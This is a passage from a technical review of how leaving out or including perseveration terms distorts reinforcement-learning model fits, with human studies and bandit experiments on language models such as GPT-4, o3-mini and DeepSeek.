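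Toyama, Katahira and Kunisato (2023) found both distortions in data from 453 people (*Examinations of Biases by Model Misspecification and Parameter Reliability of Reinforcement Learning*). On each trial of their online task, participants chose one of two monsters, then saw which one carried a 15-point win and which one carried a 15-point loss. Wins and losses were independent, so both could fall on the same monster. In one block of 100 trials, the win fell on one monster 85% of the time and on the other 15%, with occasional reversals, while losses were random. In another block, wins and losses swapped roles.

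The fitted models had separate learning rates for wins and losses, but their equations update the values the same way whichever monster the participant chose. Unequal rates therefore can't give the chosen monster an advantage, so the remaining ways to imitate repetition are slow learning and a high inverse temperature. The table gives the median estimates from the first session, for the block in which wins were predictable.

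| Parameter | Without a perseveration term | With a choice trace |
|---|---|---|
| Learning rate for wins | 0.22 | 0.51 |
| Learning rate for losses | 0.15 | 0.32 |
| Inverse temperature | 6.84 | 4.10 |

The two fits differed more for people with a larger φ, with correlations of about −0.55 for the learning rates and 0.59 for the inverse temperature. Because these correlations cannot show which fit is correct, Toyama and colleagues simulated players with fixed learning parameters and increased φ from 0 to 4. At φ = 2, close to the median in their human data, the model without a perseveration term returned about half the true learning rate. When φ was above 2, it returned more than twice the true inverse temperature.

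They also tested which distortion comes first, using a simpler task in which the simulated players had a learning rate of 0.4, an inverse temperature of 4 and a φ of 2. When they fixed the inverse temperature at its true value, the estimated learning rate was just as low. When they fixed the learning rate instead, most of the inflation in the inverse temperature disappeared. Omitting the term thus lowers the estimated learning rate, which then raises the estimated inverse temperature. In a task with stable payoffs of 90% and 10%, however, the inverse temperature rose directly.

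These errors can change a study's conclusion. Earlier experiments with this kind of task found that people learn faster from whichever type of outcome is volatile, meaning that its favoured option changes. Toyama and colleagues reproduced the finding for both wins and losses using the model without a perseveration term. When the model included a choice trace, the effect was weak for wins and absent for losses, and simulated players that didn't adjust their learning to volatility could produce it. They don't rule out an effect of volatility on learning, since other researchers have found one with a model that included a choice trace. But people or language models that differ only in how much they repeat choices can appear to differ in how fast they learn and how strongly they respond to value.

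### False asymmetry in simulated players

In *The statistical structures of reinforcement learning with asymmetric value updates* (2018), Kentaro Katahira simulated players who learned equally from good and bad outcomes but tended to repeat their choices. Katahira then fitted a model with separate learning rates for good and bad outcomes and no perseveration term. The fitted learning rate was higher for good outcomes. This artefact is called a pseudo-positivity bias, and its counterpart in tasks that show the outcomes of both options is called a pseudo-confirmation bias. Katahira also found that adding a stickiness term for the last choice does not remove the artefact if the player's choices depend on a longer history.

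Sugawara and Katahira (2021), in *Dissociation between asymmetric value updating and perseverance in human reinforcement learning*, repeated the simulation with a task that they also gave to people. Players choose between two abstract symbols and win or lose 10 points each time. Each session has four pairs of symbols, and each pair appears 24 times. In one pair, both symbols win half the time. In two others, one symbol wins 25% of the time and the other 75%. In the last pair, the rates are 17% and 83%, and they swap halfway through. Players see only the chosen symbol's outcome in one version of the task and both symbols' outcomes in the other.

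The researchers gave their perseverating players values from their human data: equal learning rates of 0.5, an inverse temperature of 0.3, and a choice trace with τ = 0.4 and φ = 1.5. The Q-values are probably measured in points, in which case a 10-point difference between them adds 3 to the log-odds, and the inverse temperature is not as low as it looks.

Across 100 simulated datasets, the model without a perseveration term gave a false positivity bias when players saw one outcome and a false confirmation bias when they saw both. The average bias, calculated from the published test statistics, was 1.7 times its standard deviation across datasets in the one-outcome version and 4.2 times in the two-outcome version. The hybrid model, which has both unequal learning rates and a choice trace, controlled the false bias and recovered the true φ. It still detected real asymmetries in players that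 had them.

A small change in the true learning rates is enough to produce this effect. For the pair that wins half the time in the version with both outcomes, supporting and opposing rates of 0.5 and 0.3 would pull the chosen symbol towards 2.5 points and the unchosen one towards −2.5, assuming that the model takes outcomes in points. The difference of 5 points, multiplied by 0.3, is 1.5, and the average rate is 0.4. On average, a gap of 0.2 between the rates would therefore have the same effect as the players' entire choice trace.

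### What happened in human data

For the human experiment, Sugawara and Katahira recruited 150 people online and analysed 143, all of whom did both versions of the task. They fitted six models, which combined equal or unequal learning rates with no perseveration term, a one-trial term or a gradual choice trace, and compared them using a score that penalises extra parameters. In the version that showed both outcomes, the model with equal learning rates and a gradual trace scored best. In the version that showed one outcome, it scored about the same as the model with unequal learning rates and a gradual trace, and both beat the rest.

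They also reanalysed two existing datasets in which the original researchers had reported asymmetric learning. Stefano Palminteri and colleagues collected one in 2017 using a very similar task, with 20 people for each version. Yael Niv and colleagues collected the other in 2012 from 16 people who chose between safe and risky payments.

The table shows how adding the perseveration term changed the estimated asymmetry. Each figure is the average asymmetry divided by its standard deviation across people, calculated from the published test statistics. Positive figures mean positivity or confirmation bias, except for tasks with both outcomes, where the statistics give only the size of the asymmetry and not its direction.

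| Data | No perseveration term | One-trial term | Gradual trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online experiment, one outcome shown | 0.39 | 0.19 | −0.05 |
| Online experiment, both shown | 1.04 | 0.77 | 0.08 |
| Palminteri and colleagues, one shown | 0.53 | 0.30 | 0.03 |
| Palminteri and colleagues, both shown | 2.50 | 1.63 | 0.53 |
| Niv and colleagues, one shown | −0.77 | −0.77 | −0.71 |

In the online experiment, models without perseveration appeared to show a clear positivity bias and an even clearer confirmation bias. With a one-trial perseveration term, both biases were smaller but still statistically significant. With a gradual perseveration trace, neither bias was distinguishable from zero. A separate analysis that assumed no particular learning model also found no sign of asymmetric learning.

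### Why the length of the choice history matters

The original analysis by Palminteri and colleagues came to a different conclusion. They had considered perseveration, but only for the last choice, and the model with unequal learning rates had fitted better. Sugawara and Katahira attribute this to the use of a one-trial term, which covers too short a choice history, instead of a gradual trace.

With the values from their simulation, τ = 0.4 and φ = 1.5, the latest choice in a long run adds 0.6 to the log-odds of repeating, and the earlier choices together add 0.9. A one-trial term leaves out the earlier choices, but it can absorb some of this 0.9 as long as the run continues, because the latest choice matches them.

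A one-trial term fails when the player makes an exception, because a single B after a long run of A turns the term fully towards B. The player's choice trace still favours A, here by 0.3, so with equal Q-values the player returns to A with a probability of 0.57. In the fitted model, only the Q-values retain information about the long run, so only they can predict this return. A high learning rate for wins and a low one for losses keep the Q-value of A high, so the likelihood still favours an asymmetry. A small estimate from a one-trial term is therefore weak evidence that perseveration is unimportant, and an asymmetry that remains after including such a term may still be false.

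### How much asymmetry is left

Sugawara and Katahira conclude that perseveration, rather than asymmetric learning, mainly governed choices in the data from Palminteri and colleagues. The evidence for this is good in the version of the task that showed one outcome. In the version that showed both outcomes, a confirmation bias remained statistically significant even with the gradual trace (p = 0.03), although the individual comparisons between learning rates were not significant. This result, from 20 people, is compatible with a real bias much smaller than the original estimate.

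Another weakness of the reanalysis is that its simulated sessions were much longer than the real ones. Sugawara and Katahira simulated 960 trials per session, ten times as many as people completed in the online experiment, and their high parameter recovery (correlations of 0.75 to 0.98) comes from sessions of that length. Toyama and colleagues tested recovery with 100 trials and found correlations of about 0.93 for φ but only 0.70 for the learning rates. With one person's data from a session of ordinary length, researchers may therefore be able to estimate perseveration more reliably than an asymmetry in learning rates, even when the model is correct.

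In the data from Niv and colleagues, people learned more from bad outcomes than from good ones, and adding a perseveration term to the model hardly changed this. The estimated perseveration parameter, φ, was close to zero, so there was little repetition to mistake for learning. Repetition would in any case have pushed the estimates towards a higher learning rate for good outcomes. The result shows that an asymmetry can remain in a hybrid model, but it does little to support the positivity biases found elsewhere.

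In this task, asymmetric learning also has a consequence that repetition alone does not. One option paid 20 cents for certain, and another paid 0 or 40 cents with equal probability. If the learning rate for bad outcomes is twice the rate for good ones, the formula gives the gamble a settling value of 13 cents, so the player avoids it even though it pays as much on average. Sugawara and Katahira suggest that the differences in risk may have encouraged asymmetric learning, and that the task's forced choices, in which participants had to take the only option offered, may have weakened the influence of earlier choices. The model comparison was less decisive than the learning rates, since the model with unequal rates fitted better than the hybrids but not significantly better than ordinary Q-learning or the models with equal rates and perseveration.

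A model can produce a false asymmetry by omitting changes in learning rates, as well as by omitting perseveration. *Learning From Success or Failure?* reports a positivity bias in the Iowa Gambling Task, a game in which players draw cards from decks with different wins and losses. The bias remained when the model controlled for repeated choices but vanished when it let learning rates change during the game. The model with constant rates better described 55 participants and the one with changing rates better described 54, so the data did not settle which was better.

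Evidence for a real bias also comes from more than one experiment. *Choice-confirmation bias and gradual perseveration in human reinforcement learning* (2023) reviews a series of studies with partial and complete feedback, and with free and forced choices, in which the fitted learning rates consistently followed the confirmatory pattern. According to Toyama and colleagues, an analysis by Palminteri found that adding perseveration at least weakens the asymmetry. Hoxha and colleagues cite a recent meta-analysis that detected both asymmetric updating and gradual perseveration in people. An asymmetry estimated without accounting for gradual perseveration is therefore likely to be too large, even where some of it is real. A hybrid model may not remove all of the excess, because it can still be biased.

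## How learning passes for perseveration

Including a perseveration term in a model helps prevent the fit from showing a false asymmetry, but the term can also absorb repetition that comes from learning. A player whose choices depend only on outcomes may then get a positive stickiness estimate, an error called pseudo-perseveration. This happens when the fitted model predicts more switching than the player's learning produces.

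### Why the last choice predicts the leftover repetition

Suppose the fitted model gives options A and B equal Q-values, while the player values one of them 0.2 more than the other. The researcher doesn't know which. With an inverse temperature of 5, the player chooses its favourite with a probability of 0.73, whatever it chose before. Two successive choices therefore match with a probability of 0.73² + 0.27², or 0.61, but the fitted model predicts 0.50. The last choice helps to predict the next one because it is evidence of which option the player prefers. If the model included a stickiness term, maximum-likelihood fitting would therefore estimate a κ of about 0.43, even though the player has no stickiness.

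Fitting the wrong learning rule can make the fitted Q-values differ from the player's own in this way. Suppose a player averages all outcomes and has seen eight wins and then two losses on A, so its estimate for A is 0.8. A model with a learning rate of 0.5 and a starting value of 0.5 puts A at only 0.25, so it predicts a switch to another option valued at 0.5. A lower learning rate would reduce the error here, but no constant rate can reproduce an average, because the weight an average gives each new outcome shrinks as outcomes accumulate.

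Forgetting has a similar effect. If the value of an unchosen option decays by 20% per trial, five trials of choosing A reduce B from 0.5 to 0.16. With A still at 0.5 and an inverse temperature of 5, this adds 1.7 to the log-odds of choosing A again. A model without forgetting keeps B at 0.5, so the whole 1.7 is attributed to its stickiness term. One safeguard is to combine the perseveration term with several learning rules, as *Dorsal prefrontal cortex drives perseverative behavior in mice* does with three Bayesian models. A perseveration estimate that stays positive under all of them is less likely to result from one wrong rule.

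The choice rule can be wrong even if the Q-values are right. In softmax, the preference for the better option depends on the difference in value, so it predicts frequent switching when the values are close. A greedy player picks the better option however small the difference is.

In an illustrative calculation, an ε-greedy player chooses at random on 10% of trials, so with two options it takes the leader 95% of the time. The leader is ahead by 1 point in half of the games and by 4 points in the other half. The best-fitting softmax without a stickiness term has an inverse temperature of 1.25, and it predicts that the player takes the leader 78% of the time in the close games and 99% of the time in the others. With a stickiness term, the inverse temperature falls to 0.69 and κ is 1.29. The term improves the log-likelihood by about 12 units over 300 trials, which would usually count as strong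 evidence for perseveration, even though this player's next choice does not depend on its last one. The term helps because the last choice was the leader on 95% of trials, so favoring the last choice approximates a preference for the leader that is the same whatever the size of the lead, which softmax alone cannot represent.

### Deterministic decoding

At temperature zero, a language model always gives its most probable answer, so a softmax-like preference produces greedy choices. For example, if the simple learner from the first section has won ten times on A and its answers are sampled, it repeats A with a probability of 0.78 after one loss and 0.63 after a second. At temperature zero, it repeats A both times and switches only after the third loss, when the value of A drops below 0.5.

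Determinism alone need not produce a false stickiness estimate. If the fitted Q-values always ranked the options as the player does, the inverse temperature could rise without limit and the model would predict every choice. In practice, some choices contradict the fitted ranking. Choosing an option whose fitted value is 0.1 lower reduces the log-likelihood by 5.0 at an inverse temperature of 50, but by only 1.0 at 5. A few such choices keep the estimated inverse temperature moderate, so when values are close, the model again predicts switches that the player never makes.

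Wang and colleagues found that models rarely switched arms under the strictest sampling settings, even when each arm gave a reward only 25% of the time. GPT-4.1 switched after 9% of losses, and DeepSeek and Gemini 2.5 after 3%. Greedy choice alone could explain such rates. But decoding probably isn't the whole explanation in every task, because Zhang and colleagues found no systematic change in their language-model fits when they varied the temperature.

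### Fits to algorithms with no repetition term

The best way to test a stickiness estimate is to fit the model to choices made by a known algorithm. Zhang and colleagues did this with ε-greedy, Upper Confidence Bound (UCB) and Thompson sampling, three bandit algorithms that have no term for repeating a choice. UCB adds a bonus to each arm's average payoff, with larger bonuses for arms it has tried less often, and takes the arm with the highest total. Thompson sampling keeps a probability distribution for each arm's average payoff, draws a value from each distribution, and takes the arm with the highest draw.

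The fitted model is a softmax with three parameters: an inverse temperature β, an uncertainty bonus for arms whose payoff is less well known, and a stickiness bonus. The stickiness bonus is inside the bracket that β multiplies, so it is a κ′ in points and has to be multiplied by β to give log-odds. The table does this for ε-greedy in a 300-round game with two arms and stable payoffs. The log-odds are approximate because they are products of group averages.

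| Share of random rounds, ε | β | κ′, in points | Log-odds of repeating, β × κ′ | Chance of repeating, other things equal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.703 | 12.5 | 8.8 | above 0.99 |
| 0.1 | 0.111 | 9.5 | 1.1 | 0.74 |
| 0.2 | 0.098 | 6.9 | 0.67 | 0.66 |
| 0.5 | 0.060 | 3.0 | 0.18 | 0.54 |
| 0.8 | 0.023 | 0.8 | 0.02 | 0.50 |
| 0.9 | 0.012 | 1.5 | 0.02 | 0.50 |

The purely greedy algorithm behaves as if the arm it just chose were worth an extra 12.5 points, in a task where the arms' average payoffs have a standard deviation of 10. As ε rises to 0.8, κ′ falls to about a sixteenth of its first value, and the effect on the log-odds almost disappears. The conversion also removes the apparent rise in κ′ in the last row.

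Zhang and colleagues attribute the false perseveration to how the algorithms choose. UCB and ε-greedy keep taking the arm with the highest score until new rewards change the order. Zhang and colleagues say that Thompson sampling similarly favours the arm with the highest estimated mean. This explanation is weaker, because Thompson sampling makes new random draws every round and settles on one arm only as its distributions narrow.

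Their main experiments used a ten-round game with two arms and a 300-round game with four arms whose payoffs drift. The next table gives those estimates in log-odds, along with estimates for people who did the same tasks.

| Player | Two arms, 10 rounds | Four arms, 300 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| UCB | 0.41 | −0.14 |
| Thompson sampling | 0.18 | −0.14 |
| ε-greedy | 0.14 | 0.67 or 0.78 |
| People | 0.47 | 0.92 |

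In the short game, UCB's perseveration estimate is nearly as high as people's. The estimates for the other two are less than two standard deviations above zero. In the four-armed game, ε-greedy's estimate is at least 70% of people's. A positive estimate of this size is therefore not enough to establish perseveration in people or language models.

The paper gives two sets of estimates for ε-greedy in the four-armed game, one with a κ′ of 6.0 and a β of 0.13, and the other with a κ′ of 15.9 and a β of 0.042. The κ′ bonuses differ by a factor of 2.6, but multiplying each by its β to put it on the log-odds scale gives 0.78 and 0.67, both clearly positive. The second set is more consistent with the paper's fit of a simpler model without stickiness, which gives a β of 0.043.

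The negative estimates contradict the paper's statement that all three algorithms perseverate. Thompson sampling's estimate is almost three standard deviations below zero, while UCB's is only 1.4 below and may be noise. Zhang and colleagues do not explain the negative estimates. UCB's design favors alternation, because each choice of an arm shrinks that arm's bonus. If two arms have equal averages and equally variable rewards, UCB alternates between them.

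The learning rule probably also contributes to the apparent perseveration. The algorithms treat payoffs as stable, so after 100 tries of an arm, a new reward moves that arm's average only about 1% of the way toward the reward. The fitted learner assumes the true rate of drift, so it moves its estimate of a repeatedly chosen arm slightly more than halfway toward each new reward, according to a calculation from the paper's stated variances. No free parameter can correct this mismatch, because Zhang and colleagues fixed the learning rule in advance.

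Such a fit can get even the sign of the uncertainty bonus wrong. UCB favours uncertain arms by design, yet its estimated bonus in the four-armed game is about −10, which implies strong avoidance of them. In the fitted model, an arm becomes more uncertain when the player doesn't choose it, so avoiding uncertainty and repeating a choice predict much the same behaviour. The uncertainty and stickiness terms can therefore account for the same choices, and adding a stickiness term to the ε-greedy fit changes the uncertainty bonus from −10.0 to −7.8.

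### Asymmetric learning and noisy values

Sugawara and Katahira tested whether a learning-rate asymmetry can also be mistaken for perseveration. Their simulated players had a φ of zero and learned at a rate of 0.5 from good outcomes and 0.2 from bad ones. In the version that showed both outcomes, these rates were reversed for the unchosen option. The researchers then fitted a model with a choice trace but equal learning rates.

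The fitted φ was positive in both versions, with an average 1.3 standard deviations above zero when players saw one outcome and 10.8 when they saw both, as calculated from the published test statistics. For players who learned more from bad outcomes, φ was negative (−0.5 and −5.8 standard deviations), so they appeared to alternate.

The equivalence in the previous section explains why the result is much clearer with both outcomes. If the model takes outcomes in points, then for a pair of symbols that each win half the time, these learning rates pull the chosen symbol's value towards 4.3 and the unchosen one's towards −4.3. Multiplied by the players' inverse temperature of 0.3, the difference between these values has on average the same effect as a choice trace with τ = 0.35 and φ = 2.6.

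The hybrid model, which includes both unequal learning rates and a choice trace, largely removed the false perseveration, so it works well when one of those components causes the repetition. But all the simulated players chose by softmax, so the test does not cover greedy players, who pick the option with the highest estimated value however small its lead. Neither component describes that behaviour, so a hybrid model fit to a greedy player's choices could still falsely indicate perseveration.

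Random errors in a player's values can have the same effect. Worthy, Cornwall and Don (2019), in *An Examination of Perseveration Terms in Reinforcement Learning Models*, tested whether perseveration terms just fit noise. They simulated players with two learning models, the basic one and one whose values also decay, neither of which had a perseveration term. In half the datasets, they added random noise to the expected values on every trial. Models with a perseveration term fitted the choices better than the models that had generated them, particularly when there was noise, but generally recovered the true parameters less well.

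Worthy and colleagues published this as a conference abstract without effect sizes, so it does not show how large the false terms were or whether they were always positive. Adding a parameter can also improve a model's fit trivially. The effect of noise is more informative. An error that stays in the player's stored value creates the kind of hidden preference that makes the last choice a useful clue.

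Worthy and colleagues conclude that simpler models may be better for prediction and for building theories. But that advice carries a risk for studies of learning rates, because leaving out perseveration produced the false asymmetries described in the previous section.

### Greedy choice in language models

Greedy choice is a serious rival explanation for long runs in language models. In *Can Large Language Models Explore In-Context?*, Krishnamurthy, Harris and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 a choice of five buttons. The best button gave a reward 60% of the time and the others 40%. The basic prompt listed all earlier rounds, and the model answered directly, at temperature zero. GPT-4 tended to keep choosing the same button for long stretches, as a greedy algorithm does.

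To measure this, the researchers counted suffix failures, runs in which the player never chooses the best arm after a certain round. They also counted how often the player chose an arm with the best average so far. The table shows both measures for games of 100 rounds. The GPT-4 figures come from only ten runs per prompt.

| Player | Runs without the best arm in the second half | Rounds spent on an arm with the best average |
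|---|---|---|
| Greedy algorithm | 48% | 100% |
| UCB | 2% | 76% |
| Thompson sampling | 1% | 62% |
| GPT-4, list of rounds | 50% | 52% |
| GPT-4, list of rounds, temperature 1 | 40% | 46% |
| GPT-4, summary of each arm | 60% | 99% |
| GPT-4, summary, hint to explore and step-by-step reasoning | 0% | 69% |

GPT-4 with the basic prompt matches the greedy algorithm in suffix failures. But it wasn't following that algorithm, because in almost half of the rounds it chose an arm that did not have the best average (last column). Its commitment must have come from something else, such as perseveration or errors in working out the averages from a list. Raising the temperature to 1 changed little, so deterministic decoding was not the main cause.

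When the prompt gave each arm's number of tries and average reward instead of the list, GPT-4 almost always chose the arm with the highest average. It still missed the best arm about as often, but the averages were now enough to explain its runs. The summary also removed the order of earlier choices, although it kept the counts.

A smaller experiment with GPT-3.5 supports the same conclusion. Krishnamurthy and colleagues showed it 30-round histories that other players had generated and asked for a single choice. It chose an arm with the best average in 34% to 50% of cases when the history was a list, depending on who had generated it, and in 82% to 94% when the history was a summary. The model had made none of the earlier choices, so its own habits could not have caused the difference. The researchers caution that these rates also vary widely for UCB, so it is hard to tell from single choices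 whether a player is too greedy.

Greedy behaviour also depended on task difficulty. With four buttons and payoffs of 75% and 25%, most GPT-4 prompts produced mostly greedy choices. Krishnamurthy and colleagues reject the idea that GPT-4 is greedy in general, because it behaved differently on the harder task.

A high share of greedy choices does not rule out perseveration either. A player that sticks to an arm out of habit counts as greedy while that arm has the best average. Habitual and greedy players choose differently when the last-chosen arm has just lost its lead, but the overall percentage combines those rounds with all the others.

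Early commitment is still common in newer systems. *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?* (2026) had language-model agents delegate work to one of two peers for 50 rounds. Over 30 runs, the agents mostly settled on one peer within the first few rounds and stayed with it, and in many runs that peer was the worse one. Either greedy choice after an unlucky start or perseveration would produce this pattern.

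Training can make a language model greedier even when it learns from an algorithm that explores. In *When Greedy Wins*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained small Qwen 2.5 models on five-armed bandits. Some models learned from worked examples of the UCB algorithm's calculations. Others learned by reinforcement learning and were rewarded for the payoffs they earned, for choosing arms with high average payoffs, or for matching UCB's choice. All saw a summary of each arm and reasoned before answering. The table compares the 7-billion-parameter model before and after some of this training, over 64 games of 300 rounds each.

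| Player | Greedy choices | Choices of the best arm | Games without the best arm in the second half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 65% | 63% | 0% |
| Trained on UCB examples | 96% | 81% | 6% |
| Rewarded for payoffs | 92% | 80% | 5% |
| Rewarded for matching UCB | 97% | 86% | 9% |
| UCB itself | 95% | 81% | 5% |
| Greedy algorithm | 98% | 72% | 25% |

The model rewarded for matching UCB found the best arm more often than UCB did, but was also more likely to abandon it. The difference in abandonment is only about three games out of 64, so the change in greedy choices is better supported. Unlike GPT-4, the untrained model was far from greedy, even though both saw a summary.

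Chen and colleagues trace the change to how UCB behaves over a game. As its uncertainty shrinks, UCB mostly picks the arm with the best average, so a model can earn most of the reward for imitation by doing the same. The trained model's written reasoning also contained an altered version of UCB's formula. In the original, an arm's bonus grows with the total number of rounds, so a neglected arm eventually gets another try. In the altered version, the bonus depends only on how often the player has tried that arm.

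With the constant of 0.5 that Chen and colleagues used, UCB's bonus for an arm tried twice grows from 0.54 at round 10 to 0.84 at round 300. The altered bonus stays at 0.37, so an arm that starts poorly may never be chosen again. The model did not follow the altered formula exactly, and when it deviated, it took the greedy option more than 86% of the time. In the formula, more past choices of an arm lower its bonus, so the formula's long runs on one arm come from the arms' average rewards, even though a stickiness term could fit those runs well.

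## What fits to language models' choices show

Zhang and colleagues included a perseveration term in the model they fitted to language models' choices, so their fit can show false perseveration. The other published studies fitted learning models without one, which can distort the estimated learning parameters.

### Estimates with a stickiness term

Zhang and colleagues tested six language models. Three were basic models (GPT-4o-mini, Gemini-2.0-flash and DeepSeek-V3), which either answered directly or were invited to "think out loud" before choosing. The other three (o3-mini, Gemini-2.5-flash and DeepSeek-R1) were thinking models, which reason before they answer. The researchers set o3-mini's thinking to low or high and switched Gemini's off or on, but DeepSeek-R1 has no such setting. Every prompt described the model as "a real human agent" playing slot machines. Each configuration played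 the 300-round game with four drifting arms 15 times and the ten-round game with two stable arms 300 times. The human data came from earlier experiments with 31 and 45 people.

The table gives the four-armed estimates in full but the two-armed ones only in log-odds. As with the fits to algorithms, the log-odds are approximate conversions that Zhang and colleagues do not make.

| Player | β, four arms | κ′, four arms | Log-odds of repeating, four arms | Log-odds of repeating, two arms |
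|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.168 | 5.5 | 0.92 | 0.47 |
| GPT-4o-mini, direct answer | 0.094 | 6.6 | 0.62 | 0.12 |
| GPT-4o-mini, thinking out loud | 0.044 | 2.4 | 0.11 | −0.03 |
| Gemini-2.0-flash, direct answer | 0.082 | 10.9 | 0.90 | 0.29 |
| Gemini-2.0-flash, thinking out loud | 0.096 | 0.7 | 0.07 | 0.57 |
| DeepSeek-V3, direct answer | 0.137 | −0.5 | −0.07 | 0.14 |
| DeepSeek-V3, thinking out loud | 0.092 | 0.8 | 0.08 | 0.64 |
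| o3-mini, low thinking | 0.073 | 12.1 | 0.88 | 1.50 |
| o3-mini, high thinking | 0.103 | −3.7 | −0.38 | 1.93 |
| Gemini-2.5-flash, thinking off | 0.100 | 4.6 | 0.46 | 0.36 |
| Gemini-2.5-flash, thinking on | 0.109 | −2.1 | −0.22 | 0.11 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.135 | −2.0 | −0.27 | 2.78 |

With four arms, o3-mini on low thinking has a κ′ more than twice as large as people's. Its bonus in log-odds is slightly smaller than theirs because its inverse temperature is less than half as high. Gemini-2.0-flash's log-odds bonus is also close to people's. A log-odds bonus of 0.9 raises the chance of repeating a choice from 0.25 to 0.45 when all four arms have equal value.

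Zhang and colleagues conclude that people perseverate in the four-armed game, whereas the language models show no consistent pattern of perseveration. That is fair across models, but the estimates are more regular when sorted by the amount of thinking. Four of the five configurations with little or no thinking have bonuses between 0.46 and 0.90, and DeepSeek-V3 is the exception. The basic models that thought out loud all have bonuses close to zero. The thinking models with full thinking all have bonuses more than three standard deviations of κ′ below zero, so noise is an unlikely explanation.

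More thinking seems to weaken o3-mini's tendency to repeat choices without reversing it. Its fitted stickiness falls from 0.88 on low thinking to −0.38 on high thinking, which on its own would mean that the model went from repeating to alternating. But stickiness covers only the most recent choice, and the fitted uncertainty bonus, which is negative for every language model in this game, also favours staying. Based on the estimates and variances that Zhang and colleagues state, the uncertainty term for o3-mini on high thinking gives an arm chosen ten times in a row an advantage of about 1.3 log-odds over the arm it replaced. Subtracting the stickiness penalty leaves 0.9. The same calculation gives 2.3 for low thinking and 0.5 for people, whose uncertainty bonus is positive.

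The models rank differently in the two-armed game. DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini on high thinking have negative perseveration bonuses with four arms but the largest bonuses with two, about six and four times people's, respectively. This change of sign suggests that perseveration is not a stable trait of a language model.

These large stickiness bonuses may not be perseveration. In the two-armed game, DeepSeek-R1 also has a large positive uncertainty bonus, 3.6 points for each point of uncertainty about an arm. After one try of one arm and five of the other, this bonus favours the less-tried arm by about 5.8 points, so the fitted player would keep going back to that arm if the stickiness bonus of 4.7 points did not cancel most of the difference. A player who tries both arms early and then commits to the better one would produce this pair of estimates, because the uncertainty bonus accounts for the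 early exploration and the stickiness bonus accounts for why the exploration stops. In a fit without stickiness, the uncertainty bonus was only 2.0.

A probit model with no stickiness term also predicts choices in these games better than a softmax model with one. In the probit model, which Zhang and colleagues fitted, the same difference in value can affect choices more when the player is less uncertain about the arms. They scored each model by its average log-likelihood per choice on runs left out of the fit, where values closer to zero are better. For DeepSeek-R1, the softmax model scored −0.267 without stickiness and −0.195 with it, while the probit model scored −0.168. The order was the same for o3-mini at both settings. It was also the same for people, so the human stickiness estimate in this game may be partly an artefact too, although the human scores were much closer together (−0.346,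 −0.335 and −0.329).

### A stationary bandit fitted without stickiness

Wang and colleagues gave DeepSeek, GPT-4.1 and Gemini-2.5 a stationary bandit task in which they chose between two planets. Each model completed 200 runs of 100 trials for each combination of reward rates and sampling settings. When both planets gave a reward 25% of the time, DeepSeek chose the same planet in at least 80% of trials in 97% of runs at the strictest sampling settings, compared with 95% of runs for Gemini and 90% for GPT-4.1. People in an earlier experiment split their choices almost evenly.

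Different runs favored different planets. Almost every run began with Planet X, yet at temperature 1 and top-p 0.5 DeepSeek chose the two planets equally often on average. The spread across runs was 0.45, close to the 0.5 that would result if every run kept to a single planet. A player that only repeated its first choice would have stayed on X. Because the models almost never switched after a win, the runs that ended on Y probably switched after early losses, which is a response to outcomes.

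Later losses had almost no effect. DeepSeek and Gemini switched after only 3% of losses. If they had been equally likely to switch after any loss, that rate implies they would have put at least 80% of their choices on one planet in only about 40% of runs, but they did so in 97% and 95% of runs, respectively. Most switches must therefore have come near the start or the end of a run, and the more natural reading is that the models switched early and then grew more committed to one planet. A one-trial stickiness term cannot produce growing commitment because its bonus is the same on every trial, but a slow choice trace or greedy choice among learned values can.

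Wang and colleagues fitted a learning model with one learning rate and an inverse temperature capped at 5. With equal payoffs, the group learning rates were between 0.09 and 0.22, and every inverse temperature was above 4.99. The researchers interpret the high inverse temperatures as genuine determinism rather than a distortion caused by the cap. At the end of the paper they are less sure, and propose adding perseveration to the model to find out whether the values are close to the cap because of determinism or because the model is misspecified.

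The limit caps how often the fitted player can repeat a choice. The prompt describes a win as 100 gold coins, but the paper counts about 25 rewards per 100 trials, which implies that a win is coded as 1 and a loss as 0. With that coding, a planet that gives a reward 25% of the time has a Q-value near 0.25. If the other planet is still at its starting value of zero, the log-odds of staying are at most about 5 × 0.25 = 1.25, a probability of 0.78. The models stayed after about 97% of losses, which is 3.5 in log-odds. The fitted model therefore falls short by more than 2 in log-odds, and by slightly more just after a loss, because the loss lowers the Q-value.

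Wang and colleagues do not explicitly state which reward values they used in the fit, but the alternatives do not remove the problem. If a loss counted as −1, the chosen planet's value would settle near −0.5 and the model would predict a switch to an untried planet. If a win counted as 100, even a small inverse temperature would produce near-certain repetition, so the estimates would not be expected to sit at the limit.

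Raising the inverse temperature to about 14 would close the gap, as would keeping it at 5 and adding a perseveration bonus of about 2.2. The published fit allowed neither, so it cannot be used to distinguish determinism from repetition. It estimated slow learning and a high inverse temperature. Toyama and colleagues produced this combination as a distortion by leaving perseveration out, but a player that really learned slowly and chose greedily would give the same estimates.

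When one planet gave a reward 75% of the time and the other 25%, the limit still allowed a Q-value of 0.75 to produce log-odds of 3.75 and a stay probability of 0.98, close to DeepSeek's and Gemini's stay rates at the strictest settings. The case for an extra repetition term therefore rests on the equal-payoff condition, where the models stayed with an option that rarely gave a reward.

That behaviour is not entirely due to strict sampling. At temperature 2 and top-p 1, with equal payoffs, DeepSeek still repeated its choice after about 91% of wins and, once past a warm-up period, 85% of losses. The mean log-odds of staying are 2.0, and a win or loss shifts them by only 0.3. Earlier wins could raise both stay rates, but wins are infrequent at these payoffs.

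### Reversals and weak learning from losses

The reversal study by Wang and colleagues tested DeepSeek-V3.2, Gemini-3-Flash and GPT-5.2 at temperature 1 and top-p 1. Each model completed 200 runs on a fixed schedule, where the three hidden states always follow the same cycle, and 200 on a random schedule, where the next state is equally likely to be either of the other two. The study used human data from an earlier reversal experiment as a reference.

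| Player and schedule | Switches after a loss | Perseveration length, in trials | Wins in 250 trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2, fixed | 3.5% | 19.6 | 84 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, random | 3.8% | 27.4 | 118 |
| Gemini-3-Flash, fixed | 23.5% | 7.2 | 126 |
| Gemini-3-Flash, random | 21.0% | 10.1 | 136 |
| GPT-5.2, fixed | 24.1% | 7.3 | 120 |
| GPT-5.2, random | 20.9% | 10.9 | 131 |
| People | 49.5% | 2.9 | 137 |

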